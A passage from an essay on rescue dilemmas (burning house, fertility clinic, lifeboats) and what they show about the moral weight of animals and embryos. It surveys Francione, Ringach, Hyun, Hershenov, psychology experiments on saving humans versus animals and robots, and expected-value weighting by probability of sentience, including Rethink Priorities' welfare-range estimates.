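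That seems right about rodeos and fur, but some conflicts would outlast abolition. Emmerman-Mazner (2012), in *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction*, argues that taking animals' interests seriously often brings conflicts to light. Her example is chicken soup, which may be an important part of someone's Jewish culture and of their relationship with their grandmother. Francione could reply that nobody has to make the soup with a chicken. He raises a harder case himself, which is that growing vegetables displaces animals and probably kills some. He thinks this differs morally from slaughter because the harm is unintended, as it is when a government builds a road knowing that some people will die on it. But the conflict between human food and animal lives remains.

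Francione is sure that all the animals in these examples can feel. Asked about insects, he says that he does not know, and adds that doubt about ants is no excuse for ignoring cows and chickens. This is a good answer to people who bring up ants to avoid talking about cows, but it gives no guidance about ants themselves. On his view they have either the full right or no right at all, depending on whether they can feel, which nobody knows.

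### Medicine as a burning house

Defenders of animal research reply that medicine is full of real emergencies. The neuroscientist Dario Ringach, who debated Francione at Rutgers University, describes the debate in Speaking of Research's *The Human or the Mouse?*. Surgeons can replace a failing heart valve with one from a pig, and researchers used primates to develop the polio vaccine. Ringach says researchers regard such situations, and the AIDS epidemic in Africa, as comparable to the burning house. No one created these diseases as an excuse to use animals. If we may put a human before a pig in a fire, it is hard to see why we may not do so in a hospital.

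Ringach also uses the fire against Francione's theory as a whole. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a human and a mouse deserve exactly the same moral consideration, a rescuer may toss a coin to decide which of them to save.
2. A rescuer may not toss a coin.
3. So a human and a mouse do not have equal moral status.
4. Every theory on which their status is unequal allows some experiments on animals.

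By Ringach's count, Francione and about five of the 120 people in the audience were willing to toss the coin. Ringach thinks a human loses more by dying because humans have plans and hopes for the future, and he quotes both Singer and Regan in support.

The scale of the benefits strengthens the argument, since a vaccine protects children for generations, whereas a fire threatens one child. The reviewer in The New Republic, who found Francione's discussion of research thin, points out that experiments have also led to much better care for dogs, cats and horses, so animals would lose something too if the research stopped. Francione allows that people may harm animals when it is really necessary. If few things are strictly necessary, as the reviewer says, then saving hundreds or thousands of lives is as necessary as anything else.

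Ringach reports that Francione answered in the debate that the polio vaccine had not really required animals, which Ringach says contradicts statements by Albert Sabin, who developed one of the vaccines. This defence is risky because it makes the ethics depend on the history of virology. Francione gives a better answer in his book. He argues that experiments on unwilling humans would give much better data about human illness than animal experiments, because nobody would have to extrapolate from another species. We rule them out anyway, and no one concludes that we care more about the potential subjects than about the patients. A reader commenting on Ringach's article objects that researchers drag the animal into the burning house and then argue about who should live.

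The commenter is right that the hospital case differs from the burning house. Both victims are in danger in the fire, but the patient's heart disease did not endanger the pig. This difference does not show that using the pig is wrong, though. When Francione compares using pigs with using human subjects, he assumes that pigs have the same right as humans not to be used, and Ringach denies this.

The coin toss is a separate and real problem for Francione, but it does not support Ringach's conclusion. Regan's position shows that someone can refuse to toss the coin without accepting unequal status or permitting research, as long as they give up the view that all lives have equal weight.

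Francione could instead reject the second premise. He argues that intuitions are unreliable where prejudice is widespread, since a white person in 1830 would have found it obvious that a white person should be saved before a black person. When a commenter made a similar point, Ringach replied that ethics has to rely partly on intuition. The 1830 example shows that a nearly universal verdict can be wrong, but not that this one is. If the mouse does have a smaller stake in the future, that is a legitimate reason for the verdict, unlike skin colour.

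### The child and the embryos

The health-law scholar George Annas published a version of the clinic case in 1989, with a baby and frozen embryos. The philosopher Michael Sandel later presented another version to the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body. Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen, who oppose abortion, retell Sandel's version in Public Discourse. In their retelling, Jones is escaping from a burning building and can save either ten frozen embryos or a five-year-old girl. In 2017 the writer Patrick Tomlinson tweeted a version with 1,000 embryos. The anti-abortion group MCCL (2017) quotes his conclusion that a child is worth more than a thousand embryos, or ten thousand, or a million. Horn (2025), in *Embryos or Babies?*, replies to a version with 100 embryos and a toddler.

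Unlike the burning house, the clinic has more beings on the losing side, and the argument depends on this. Hyun (2022), in *The Burning Fertility Clinic Argument Is Not Convincing*, sets it out with five embryos and one newborn:

1. If embryos are people, a rescuer must save the five embryos rather than the newborn.
2. It is not true that a rescuer must save the embryos.
3. So embryos are not people.

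Hyun uses "people" to mean beings with the basic moral rights that adult humans have. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise depends on the principle that a rescuer must always save the larger group. Hyun gives a counterexample. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people who are awake or six who are in temporary comas. The six would feel nothing in the fire, and they have inhaled so much smoke that they will almost certainly die soon even if rescued. The rescuer should save the five, even though the six are undoubtedly people too.

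Critics of the argument, including the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, who calls the scenario "the embryo rescue case", have proposed many such explanations for saving the child. George and Tollefsen mention that the girl would suffer pain and terror and that her family would grieve more than anyone would for the embryos. In a Boston Pilot column from the National Catholic Bioethics Center, a man can save either his wife or his three daughters. Saving his wife would not mean that he judges his daughters less human or agrees to experiments on them. The column also suggests that some parents would save their own embryos before another couple's newborn. Christopher Kaczor points to effects on third parties, which might require a rescuer to save a president before 100 citizens.

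Another explanation is that death harms a five-year-old more than an embryo. *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?* (Hershenov 2020) cites Liao and Kaczor for the idea that death is a greater harm to someone with psychological ties to their own future, such as plans that death would frustrate. An embryo has no such ties. But an embryo that would otherwise grow up loses more years of life than a five-year-old does, so the explanation works only if losing years harms a being less when it has no psychological connection to them. It also works less well for a newborn, who has hardly any plans, than for a five-year-old.

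The chances of survival may explain more than any of this. Suppose for illustration that a rescued child will certainly live, while each rescued embryo has a 1 in 500 chance of surviving the thaw and having a woman willing to carry it. Rescuing ten embryos would then save 10 × 1/500 = 0.02 lives on average, and rescuing 1,000 would save 2. Someone who thought every embryo was a full person and tried to save the most lives would choose the child in Sandel's case and the embryos in Tomlinson's.

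George and Tollefsen accept something close to this. They think saving the embryos would become obligatory at some number, which they cannot specify, if there were great confidence that all or most of them would be carried to birth. They add that this condition is almost never met. Some rescued embryos do become children, though. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a police crew saved a canister of 1,400 embryos from a New Orleans hospital, and a boy named Noah was born from one of them sixteen months later.

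### Making the baby more like the embryo

The legal scholar Kate Greasley has tried to rule out these other explanations. In her version, as Hershenov describes it, the baby is an orphan whom nobody will miss, smoke has knocked it unconscious, and the rescuer has no special duty to anyone in the building. Greasley thinks the rescuer should obviously still save the baby, even over five embryos, and that the best explanation is that the baby and the embryos differ in moral status.

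Hershenov replies that she has left the prospects of survival unequal. When army surgeons operate first on the soldier they are more likely to save, they do not rank the other soldier as a lesser being. He therefore changes the case to make the baby's prospects as poor as the embryo's. In his version, the baby is also frozen, with the same odds of surviving the thaw, and has failing kidneys, so a volunteer will have to spend nine months physically connected to it. He says it is then much less obvious that the baby should come first.

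Hyun also rejects the argument, but in nearly the same case he still finds it plausible that the newborn should come first. A reader commenting on his article would save the five embryos. Each correction has made the comparison fairer but also more unusual, and nobody has much practice judging what we owe to orphans who need to use another person's kidneys for nine months.

Hershenov also adapts a more natural case from George and Tollefsen, in which a rescuer can save either four pregnant women or three mothers with their three children. Hershenov suspects that many people would save the pregnant women because that saves eight human beings rather than six. But he stipulates that the women are visibly far along, so that miscarriage is unlikely. People's choice in this case therefore concerns fetuses much closer to birth than the embryos in the clinic.

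Hyun answers the corrected argument with a dilemma. He replaces the five embryos with five frozen ten-week fetuses and asks whether the rescuer now has stronger reasons to save them. It is plausible that the rescuer should save the fetuses before the newborn. If the reasons are no stronger than they were for the embryos, it is equally plausible that the rescuer should save the embryos before the newborn. If the reasons are stronger, some feature must make the fetuses more important than the embryos. Neither the embryos nor the fetuses are likely to be conscious, so that feature is probably physical, such as a developing brain. But the newborn has a developing brain too, which would be a reason to save the newborn even if the embryos are people.

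Accepting the second half of this dilemma means conceding much of what the argument's defenders wanted to show. If a developing brain makes a being more important, then embryos may be people and still have less moral weight than a newborn. The first half depends on how ten-week fetuses strike us, and Hyun supports it with pictures of them. Francis Beckwith, another critic of the argument, thinks that people undervalue embryos because embryos do not look like us. If appearance can mislead people in this way, Hyun's pictures can mislead them too.

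Hendricks (2019), in *Why the embryo rescue case is a bad argument against embryonic personhood*, uses cognitive science to extend Beckwith's suspicion. People readily see agency in things that move towards goals or frighten them, and embryos do neither. We would therefore struggle to see embryos as persons even if they were, so our failure to do so is poor evidence that they aren't. This weakens the intuition without showing that it is false. An animal that hardly moves and has no face would also be less likely to be rescued from a burning house, even if it could feel a great deal.

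### One inference, several conclusions

The burning-house and fertility-clinic arguments have the same form: we would save A over B, so B lacks something. Whether such an argument works depends on what B is supposed to lack.

| Conclusion from "we would save A over B" | Burning house: A is a child, B a dog | Fertility clinic: A is a child, B some embryos | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B does not count | Dogs have no moral standing | Embryos have no moral standing | No. A parent who saves their own baby first does not deny that the other baby counts |
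| Others may use B | People may eat dogs or experiment on them | Researchers may destroy embryos for stem cells | No. Saving a baby before an old person does not permit anyone to take the old person's organs |
| B counts less than A | A dog has less moral weight than a child | An embryo has less moral weight than a child | Only if nothing else explains the choice |
| Something gives the rescuer a stronger reason to save A | The child's greater loss, perhaps, or a parent's love | The child's pain, perhaps, or better prospects | Yes, if the choice is right |

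The clinic case supports the third conclusion better than the house case does, because the choice is still to save the child even when many embryos could be saved instead. But someone who accepts a rule like Regan's worse-off principle could save one child over a million embryos and still consider them all equals.

The second conclusion tempts people on both sides of the abortion debate. In *The Pregnancy Rescue Case*, Hendricks describes a nurse who discovers that two doctors have gone to the wrong rooms. One is about to perform an abortion on Sarah, who is in a permanent coma. The other is about to perform liposuction on Judy, who came for an abortion and will miss the last legal day for one if the liposuction goes ahead. The nurse can reach only one room. Hendricks says that the nurse should save Sarah's fetus, and infers that abortion is typically wrong even if fetuses are not persons.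 *Ectogenesis rescue case* (2024) objects that the nurse could save both. Even if she could not, the case would show only which of two harms a bystander should prevent. We would need a further premise to conclude what Judy may do about her own pregnancy, just as we need one to move from whom we should save in a fire to what we may eat.

### What has to be equal

A rescue choice is evidence of moral weight, or of the rescuer's credence that a being is sentient, only when other explanations are out of the way. The cases above show what has to be the same on both sides:

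- the number of beings, unless the rescuer is deliberately varying it to find the point at which the choice changes;
- the pain and fear that each would feel in the fire;
- the rescuer's ties and duties to each;
- the effects on everyone else, including grief, dependants and the loss of a president;
- the chance of living once out of the fire, and how much help from others that would take;
- what each has done, since nobody saves Hitler on the strength of his species;
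- how each came to be in danger, and whether the rescuer would be killing one or only leaving it behind;
- how easily the rescuer can see each as someone, given its looks and movements;
- what each would lose by dying.

The last item depends on the purpose of the test. Someone testing Kagan's hierarchy has to hold the loss equal, but someone who wants to know the total weight of a life should let the loss vary, because it is part of that weight.

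Even with every confounding factor removed, people's choices in either fire would reveal little about how likely they think sentience is, because hardly anyone doubts that the dog can feel or believes that an embryo a few days old can. The dispute about the embryo is ethical. Francione holds that a fetus that has never been conscious has no interests, while George and Tollefsen hold that an embryo is already a human being with full and equal dignity. They could agree on every fact about the embryo's nervous system and still disagree about the fire.

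## What people choose in rescue experiments

Philosophers on every side of these arguments rely on what most people would do in a fire or a lifeboat. Psychologists have put such choices to several thousand people. Most adults choose to save the human, but a large minority would save their own pet over a stranger, and many young children cannot choose between a person and a dog.

### Two sinking boats

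Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told children and adults that two boats were sinking and that nobody on board could swim. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs. One of the boats had a single passenger, and the other had 1, 2, 10 or 100. Participants could save one boat or answer "can't decide". The main results come from 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults.

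With one passenger in each boat, 85% of the adults saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. The children did favour people over pigs, by 57% to 18%, though the adults did so by 93% to 3%. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. (The paper's abstract has "almost all" adults saving one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.)

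The pattern remained when the researchers excluded children who had saved ten plates over one person, so the children were not simply picking the larger number. They were not only reporting whom they liked either, because the answers were much the same as in the first study when 61 children and 64 adults in a second study said which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) replicated the difference between children and adults in Poland.

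Participants in the main study also rated how smart humans, dogs and pigs are, how much pain they can feel, and how sad and scared they can be. Children and adults gave similar ratings, so beliefs about animal minds do not explain why they chose so differently. Within each group, people who saw a bigger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more strongly, but the perceived gap in sentience did not significantly predict their choices. These ratings measured how much people think dogs and pigs can feel, not how likely they think it is that the animals feel at all. Few people seriously doubt that dogs and pigs can feel, so the result might be quite different for animals whose sentience is less certain, such as beetles.

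### A pet and a tourist

The animals in the lifeboat scenarios belonged to nobody in particular. In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013) asked 573 people to imagine a bus bearing down on a pet and a human, with time to save only one. The human was in turn a foreign tourist, a stranger from the participant's home town, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent and a sibling. The pet was either the participant's own or someone else's.

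Of these participants, 40.2% would save their own pet over the tourist, but only 12.6% would save someone else's. About 2% would save their own pet over a grandparent or a sibling. The 40.2% figure may be too high for the general population, since about three quarters of the sample owned pets and some participants came from a social website for pet owners. The makeup of the sample matters less for the gap between 40.2% and 12.6%, because the same people answered both questions. Someone else's dog feels as much as one's own and would lose as much by dying, so the gap must come from the participants' attachment to their pets.

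Their reasons fit this explanation. Among people who saved the tourist and gave a reason, 91.9% said that human life is more valuable than animal life. Among those who saved the pet, 59.7% mentioned their bond with it or with animals generally. Almost all of the second group could have chosen the pet without believing that a dog is worth more than a tourist, just as parents can put their own child first without believing that the child is worth more than other children.

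### Equal minds

Attachment explains why some people save the animal, but most save the human. An obvious explanation for this preference is that humans have more complex minds. In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation in six experiments with American adults.

In one experiment, 250 participants had enough medicine to save either a cognitively impaired human or a chimpanzee from a lethal disease. Each patient had one of two levels of mental capacity. Those at the lower level had no self-awareness and could not plan, while those at the higher level had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. The instructions said that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all the patients could suffer equally.

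When the human and the chimpanzee were both at the higher level, 78% of participants saved the human. When both were at the lower level, 77% did. Even when only the chimpanzee was at the higher level, 66% saved the human and 14% the chimpanzee. These figures exclude 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of humans at the same level. The pattern held after also excluding people who thought the chimpanzees were less able to suffer than the humans.

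A second experiment, with 253 participants, added imaginary chimpanzees and humans whose minds scientists had enhanced, some beyond the normal human level. The share who leaned towards saving the human was 85% when the human had the more advanced mind, 70% when the two were equal and 53% when the chimpanzee's mind was more advanced. Beliefs about mental capacity therefore explain part of the preference for humans, but most participants favoured the human even when the human's mind was not the more advanced one. The percentages do not measure how strongly participants leaned.

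The table sets some of these results beside those for the boats and the bus.

| Choice | Saved the human | No preference or undecided | Saved the animal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or dog (children) | 35% | 37% | 28% | Wilks et al. |
| Person or dog (adults) | 85% | 7% | 8% | Wilks et al. |
| Tourist or own pet | 59.8% | No such option | 40.2% | Topolski and colleagues |
| Tourist or someone else's pet | 87.4% | No such option | 12.6% | Topolski and colleagues |
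| Human or chimpanzee, both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% | Caviola and colleagues |
| Human at the lower level or chimpanzee at the higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% | Caviola and colleagues |

Some philosophers would say that every human, even one with severe impairments, has a higher status because members of our species typically have advanced minds. To test whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues asked 559 participants to choose between humans and imaginary aliens. Some read that the alien species typically had advanced minds, and others that it typically had basic ones. Across the different pairings, 55% favoured the human when the alien species was typically advanced and 60% when it was typically basic, which was not a significant difference. When monkeys replaced the aliens, 85% favoured the human.

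The most informative experiment for the lifeboat debate varied the rescuer's species. The 214 participants judged what the rescuer should do when all the beings involved had equally advanced minds. When a human had to choose between saving a human and saving an alien, 48% said the rescuer should save the human and 51% said to flip a coin. When the rescuer was an alien of a third species, 18% said to save the human and 72% said to flip a coin.

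Michael's argument that human lives are worth more relied on cases with a human rescuer. Here, a rescuer with no ties to either victim has almost no preference. Michael could accept this, because two victims with equal minds would presumably lose about as much by dying, so his theory gives no reason to prefer either. The human rescuer's remaining preference looks like loyalty to one's own kind. A proper test of his theory would have an alien choose between a human and a dog.

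### Robots with feelings

Robots are closer to the doubtful cases than chimpanzees, which can certainly feel. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes experiments by Sari Nijssen and colleagues in which participants decided whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. The more human the robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that participants were also less likely to sacrifice a robot if they had read a description of it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions.

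It is hard to tell which part of such a story affects people's choices. The story describes the robot's thoughts as well as its pain, and people may sympathize more with a character than with an anonymous machine. The result also does not show what participants believed. Some may have accepted that the robot could feel, while others may have thought this slightly more likely than before or simply disliked the idea of destroying it.

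Past conduct also affects such choices. In the *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* experiments, preschool children generally favoured humans over robots, but also favoured those who had behaved well. They thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but made no such distinction when both had behaved well. The researchers did not measure whether the children thought robots could feel.

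### Whether people weigh sentience at all

None of these experiments told participants how probable it was that a being could feel. More recently, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, also varied cognitive capacity, asking children and adults in the United States and Spain to choose between humans and monkeys with different capacities. The evidence on whether people use sentience as a tie-breaker or a multiplier is therefore indirect.

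When people choose between a human and an animal, species seems to matter much more than sentience. Most people chose the human over a chimpanzee that could suffer just as much. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reviews evidence that people give humans greater protection than animals even when the humans have no capacity for suffering.

The robot experiments suggest that sentience matters more to people when the being is not human. They also count against the idea that people use sentience only to break ties. Participants had to decide whether to sacrifice one robot to save several injured people, which was not a tie, yet a story about the robot's feelings changed some of their decisions. If the story did this by making them think the robot could feel, they gave its feelings some independent importance. But they need not have treated sentience as a multiplier.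 Some may have thought that nobody may sacrifice a feeling being for others, no matter how many people it would save.

Caviola and colleagues found a similar gap between helping and harming. In their last experiment, 82% of participants would help a human rather than a monkey, but only 57% would actively harm a monkey to help a human. This fits Francione's claim that choosing not to save an animal from a fire is different from using it. The comparison is imperfect because participants who refused to harm the monkey did nothing, while both options in the helping case meant helping either the human or the monkey.

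The boat dilemmas come closest to measuring how many dogs people weigh against one person. An adult who saves one person over 100 dogs, and is certain that dogs can feel, either gives each dog less than a hundredth of a person's moral weight or does not add up the dogs' claims at all. The 61% who made this choice may include people of both kinds. Most of the children preferred several dogs to one person, so any extra weight they gave the person for being human was small enough for a few more dogs to outweigh. Their choices show how they treated species, but not how they would treat doubt about sentience.

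An experiment could test how doubt about sentience affects people's choices. One group of participants would read that scientists think it 20% likely that a certain creature can feel, and that if it can, it has as much to lose as a human. Another group would read that the creature certainly feels but has one fifth as much to lose. The researchers would then vary the number of creatures. People who use probability as a multiplier should switch from saving the human to saving the creatures at the same number in both groups. If the first group switched at a higher number, its members would be discounting the creatures for uncertainty by more than the 20% probability implies. The main difficulty would be getting participants to accept the description, as the 41 exclusions in the chimpanzee experiment show.

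### What the intuitions are evidence of

Kagan and Michael both use judgements about simple rescues as evidence about moral weight. Their best defence begins with a point Ringach made in defending his own use of the fire example, that every moral theory must at some point be tested against judgements about particular cases. Finding the psychological cause of a judgement does not show that the judgement is false. Suppose that people save humans largely because they are human. This discredits their choice only if being human is morally irrelevant, and no experiment can establish that. Parents save their own children because the children are theirs, and few people think this explanation shows that the parents are wrong.

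Defenders can add that the preference for humans is more than a gut reaction. In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people prioritised humans over animals more when they deliberated than when they thought emotionally. Participants in *Humans first* also favoured humans less strongly when the chimpanzees' minds were more advanced, a feature many philosophers consider relevant.

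One argument against treating these choices as evidence of moral weight is that they depend heavily on things that cannot affect it, such as whether a dog belongs to the participant or whether the rescuer is an alien. Caviola and colleagues first treat a choice to save someone as a sign that participants consider that individual more important, but later accept that partiality can lead to the same choice without any difference in moral status. They suggest that the preference for humans may be in-group favouritism, like loyalty to a nation or a religion.

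This objection is especially damaging to anyone who thinks that humans come first because they have more to lose. If the intuition depended on how much humans have to lose, it should disappear when a human can no longer suffer and, as Kahane and Caviola put it, arguably has no interests of any kind, but it persists. Someone who gives humans priority simply for being human can welcome this result, but Michael and Regan cannot, because they think the size of the loss settles the choice.

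In the main boat study, children who regularly spent time with dogs valued them more highly relative to humans than other children did, although the smaller second study found no significant effect. Wilks et al. think that adults may have learned their much stronger preference for humans from the society around them. A learned preference can still be correct, but adults learn how much pigs matter from people who eat them and so have an interest in valuing them less. Earlier research that Caviola and colleagues review found that people attribute less capacity to suffer to animals they class as food. Wanting to eat an animal could therefore lower both the weight people give it and their credence that it feels.

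The dispute about large numbers is harder to settle. Critics can say that nobody can picture 100 deaths, so people who save one human over 100 dogs have failed to respond to the number. Defenders can point to a large study of self-driving car dilemmas, cited by Wilks et al., in which the two strongest preferences worldwide were for saving more lives and for saving humans over animals. People who normally count lives may be ignoring the number of dogs on principle, as Regan did. The boat study cannot separate these explanations because it included no choice between groups of dogs. Someone who follows Regan's principles would still save 100 dogs before ten, but someone who cannot respond to large numbers might see little difference between them.

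The critics have the better argument about how much more a human matters than a dog, because the apparent exchange rate depends on ownership, loyalty and perhaps a failure to take in the numbers. But they have not shown that the two matter equally. Participants gave some priority to more advanced minds even when choosing between two chimpanzees, where neither loyalty to humans nor attachment to a pet could favor either animal. In the first chimpanzee experiment, 48% chose to save the one with higher mental capacities, 51% thought it equally right to save either, and fewer than 1% chose the other.

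## Multiplying a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient

Some philosophers think people should multiply a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient, though none of those experiments shows that people do so. *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) compares three rules for dealing with beings that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as if they are not, a precautionary principle requires us to treat them as if they are, and an expected value principle requires us to multiply our credence that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one, though he thinks they make morality more demanding and leave us less sure what to do than we might have expected.

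A rescuer also has to consider how many beings are in danger and how likely the rescue is to succeed. For a rescue, the calculation becomes:

> Expected value = number of beings × credence in sentience × what each has at stake if sentient × chance that the rescue works

Suppose six unfamiliar creatures are drowning near the shore. The rescuer has a credence of 0.2 that they are sentient, thinks each would then lose as much as a human, and has a 0.9 chance of getting them out. Saving them is worth 6 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.08 human lives. A human is drowning further out, and the rescuer has a 0.5 chance of reaching them, so that attempt is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The rescuer should go to the creatures. (This assumes that everyone left behind will die. If some would survive anyway, the last factor should be the difference that the rescuer makes to their chances.)

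### A risk like any other

The argument for the principle is that even a chance of harming someone matters. Sebo imagines someone who accepts sentientism and is 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing, but 10% confident in one on which they feel something. It seems wrong for this person to act as if plants certainly felt nothing.

People already reason this way when they are unsure whether anyone is in danger. Suppose a rescue crew hears tapping under a collapsed house and thinks there is a 30% chance that it comes from a trapped person and a 70% chance that it comes from a loose pipe. The crew shouldn't wait for proof that a person is there before it starts digging. But if it can dig in only one place and knows that someone is alive under the house next door, it should dig next door first. On the expected value principle, a rescuer should likewise give a beetle's possible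 suffering some weight, but less than if the beetle were known to be sentient.

Sebo's example shows that a 10% chance of sentience should affect the decision somehow, but not that we should multiply by 0.1. The case for multiplying is that the strength of our reason to help seems to depend on both how likely the beings are to be sentient and how many of them there are. Rules that count every being above a probability threshold equally and every being below it for nothing leave out one or both of these factors.

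### The laboratory fire

*The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience* (Shriver, 2020) tests such rules with a fire at a university's agricultural research facility. The humans have escaped, and a team of volunteer firefighters has time to save only one group of animals: ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants. Any animal saved will live for exactly two more months in reasonable comfort, and the rest, including the fish, will suffocate. One firefighter has brought a neuroscience textbook, and the team leader wonders whether it is worth reading on the way.

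Shriver assumes for simplicity that all the animals' experiences would be equally intense if they had any, and that the aim is to save as many sentient lives as possible. He then supposes that we have good reason to hold the following credences:

| Animals | Number | Credence in sentience | Expected number of sentient lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Chickens | 15 | 0.80 | 12 |
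| Fish | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Ants | 70 | 0.10 | 7 |

The team should save the fish. The 0.6 doesn't have to be exact, because saving the fish is better than saving the chickens as long as the credence that fish are sentient is above 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24.

A team that followed the theory of consciousness it favoured might choose differently. If the theory required a kind of feedback loop between the thalamus and the cortex, cows and chickens might count as sentient while fish and ants did not, and the team would save the chickens. If the theory were wrong about fish, 35 more sentient animals would die than necessary. Shriver then raises the number of fish to 500 and to 5,000. At some point most people would save the fish in case the theory was wrong, but a team that relied only on the theory would always save the chickens.

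A rule that counts every animal equally once there is enough evidence for its sentience ignores any further differences in the strength of that evidence. If ants passed the test, rescuers would have to save them whenever they outnumbered the other animals. Shriver's clearest example is a choice between 99 cows, which meet ten plausible criteria for sentience, and 100 chickens, which meet only one. The rule would save the chickens because there is one more of them. He thinks precautionary rules should be used to decide which animals deserve basic protection, but not to choose between groups of animals.

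Shriver describes saving the fish as the option most likely to save the most sentient animals. That is true here, but the calculation gives the expected number of sentient animals saved, which is 30 for the fish. If the fish are all sentient or all insentient, saving them will save either 50 sentient lives or none. Saving the fish is the best choice if fish feel and ants don't, which has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 on Shriver's figures. If the terrarium held 1,000 ants, saving them would have the highest expected value, at 100, but there would still be a 90% chance that none of them could feel. Whether a rescuer should accept such a gamble depends on their attitude to risk.

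Animal advocates use the same arithmetic to choose their campaigns. According to Shriver, Americans slaughter about 7 billion broiler chickens and 34 million cows a year, or roughly 205 chickens for every cow. Cows may be slightly more likely to be sentient, but that difference is too small to outweigh the difference in numbers.

### What each animal has to lose

Shriver set the stakes equal to keep his example simple. To relax this assumption, we need each animal's welfare range, which is the distance between the worst and the best it can feel at any one time. We express these ranges as fractions of a human's. In this table, we use invented ranges and assume that two comfortable months are worth the same fraction of each animal's range.

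| Animals | Expected number of sentient lives saved | Invented welfare range | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Chickens | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Fish | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Ants | 7 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Now the team should save the cows, and the fish drop to third place, even though there is no new evidence about whether fish are sentient. The fish would come first again if their range were above about 0.16.

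We need to estimate the credence and the welfare range separately before multiplying them, because different evidence bears on each. If crabs give up a good shelter to escape an electric shock, that is some evidence that they feel pain, but little evidence about whether the pain is as bad as a human's or a thousandth as bad. Someone who combines the two questions into a single number for "how sentient" a crab is may also use the same observation to discount the crab's interests twice without noticing, once because it might not feel and again because its feelings might be faint.

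In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Višak argues that beings of different species have the same capacity for welfare, whatever their cognitive abilities. If so, Shriver's simplification was correct and the team should save the fish.

### Estimates from Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, has tried to estimate both inputs. It assumes hedonism (the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences) and unitarianism rather than Kagan's hierarchy. It published welfare ranges for eleven farmed species in January 2023. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* (Duffy), the project's technical report, explains the method and gives credences in sentience for eighteen kinds of animal.

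To estimate the credences, the researchers looked for evidence of traits that may indicate sentience, such as learning to avoid a food or finding a way through unfamiliar places. They rated how likely each animal was to have each trait, with "likely yes", for example, meaning a probability between 0.75 and 1. They then simulated each animal 10,000 times, with each trait randomly present or absent according to these probabilities. Unconscious processes in humans show some of the same traits, so they compared the animal's total with the total for those processes. A higher total raised their initial credence and a lower one reduced it.

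The project took its starting credences from estimates that three researchers made in 2019. Those estimates did not cover carp or salmon, so the project used the ones for crabs. The median credence for both fish was 0.31 before the new evidence and 0.33 after it, so the published figure for fish mostly reflects the earlier judgement about crabs. The updating formula includes an exponent of ¼, which limits how far the evidence can move a credence. Duffy calls this step "somewhat arbitrary" and says that ½ or ⅙ would have been equally justified.

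Welfare ranges were harder to estimate because there is no agreed way to measure the intensity of a feeling. The researchers started with possible functions of feelings, such as signaling that something is good or bad, letting an animal compare its options, or helping it learn. They searched for over 100 traits connected with these functions, added up the ones each animal was likely to have, and divided by the total for a human, assuming that humans have them all. They averaged several models that turn these totals into ranges in different ways, along with one that compares numbers of neurons. They also made a partial adjustment for how fast an animal's vision works, in case animals with faster senses fit more experience into each second. Finally, they multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient.

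The table gives medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The figures in the right-hand column already account for the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying them by that probability again would discount its interests twice.

| Animal | Probability of sentience | Welfare range relative to a human's, already multiplied by that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.973 (0.737–0.990) | 0.515 (0.005–1.031) |
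| Chickens | 0.904 (0.629–0.990) | 0.332 (0.002–0.869) |
| Octopuses | 0.775 (0.439–0.990) | 0.213 (0.004–1.471) |
| Carp | 0.328 (0.081–0.912) | 0.089 (0–0.568) |
| Bees | 0.422 (0.038–0.905) | 0.071 (0–0.461) |
| Salmon | 0.327 (0.078–0.909) | 0.056 (0–0.513) |
| Crayfish | 0.327 (0.082–0.910) | 0.038 (0–0.491) |
| Shrimp | Not studied; crabs' starting credences used | 0.031 (0–1.149) |
| Crabs | 0.308 (0.078–0.850) | 0.023 (0–0.414) |
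| Black soldier flies | 0.218 (0.079–0.574) | 0.013 (0–0.196) |
| Silkworms | 0.039 (0.002–0.239) | 0.002 (0–0.073) |

The intervals are so wide that the top of the range for chickens is more than 400 times the bottom, and the range for shrimp runs from zero to above the human value. Much of this width comes from the neuron-count model, although it has only one ninth of the total weight. Without it, Duffy's interval for chickens starts at 0.086 instead of 0.002, while the median hardly changes. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out the possibility that the whole method is mistaken.

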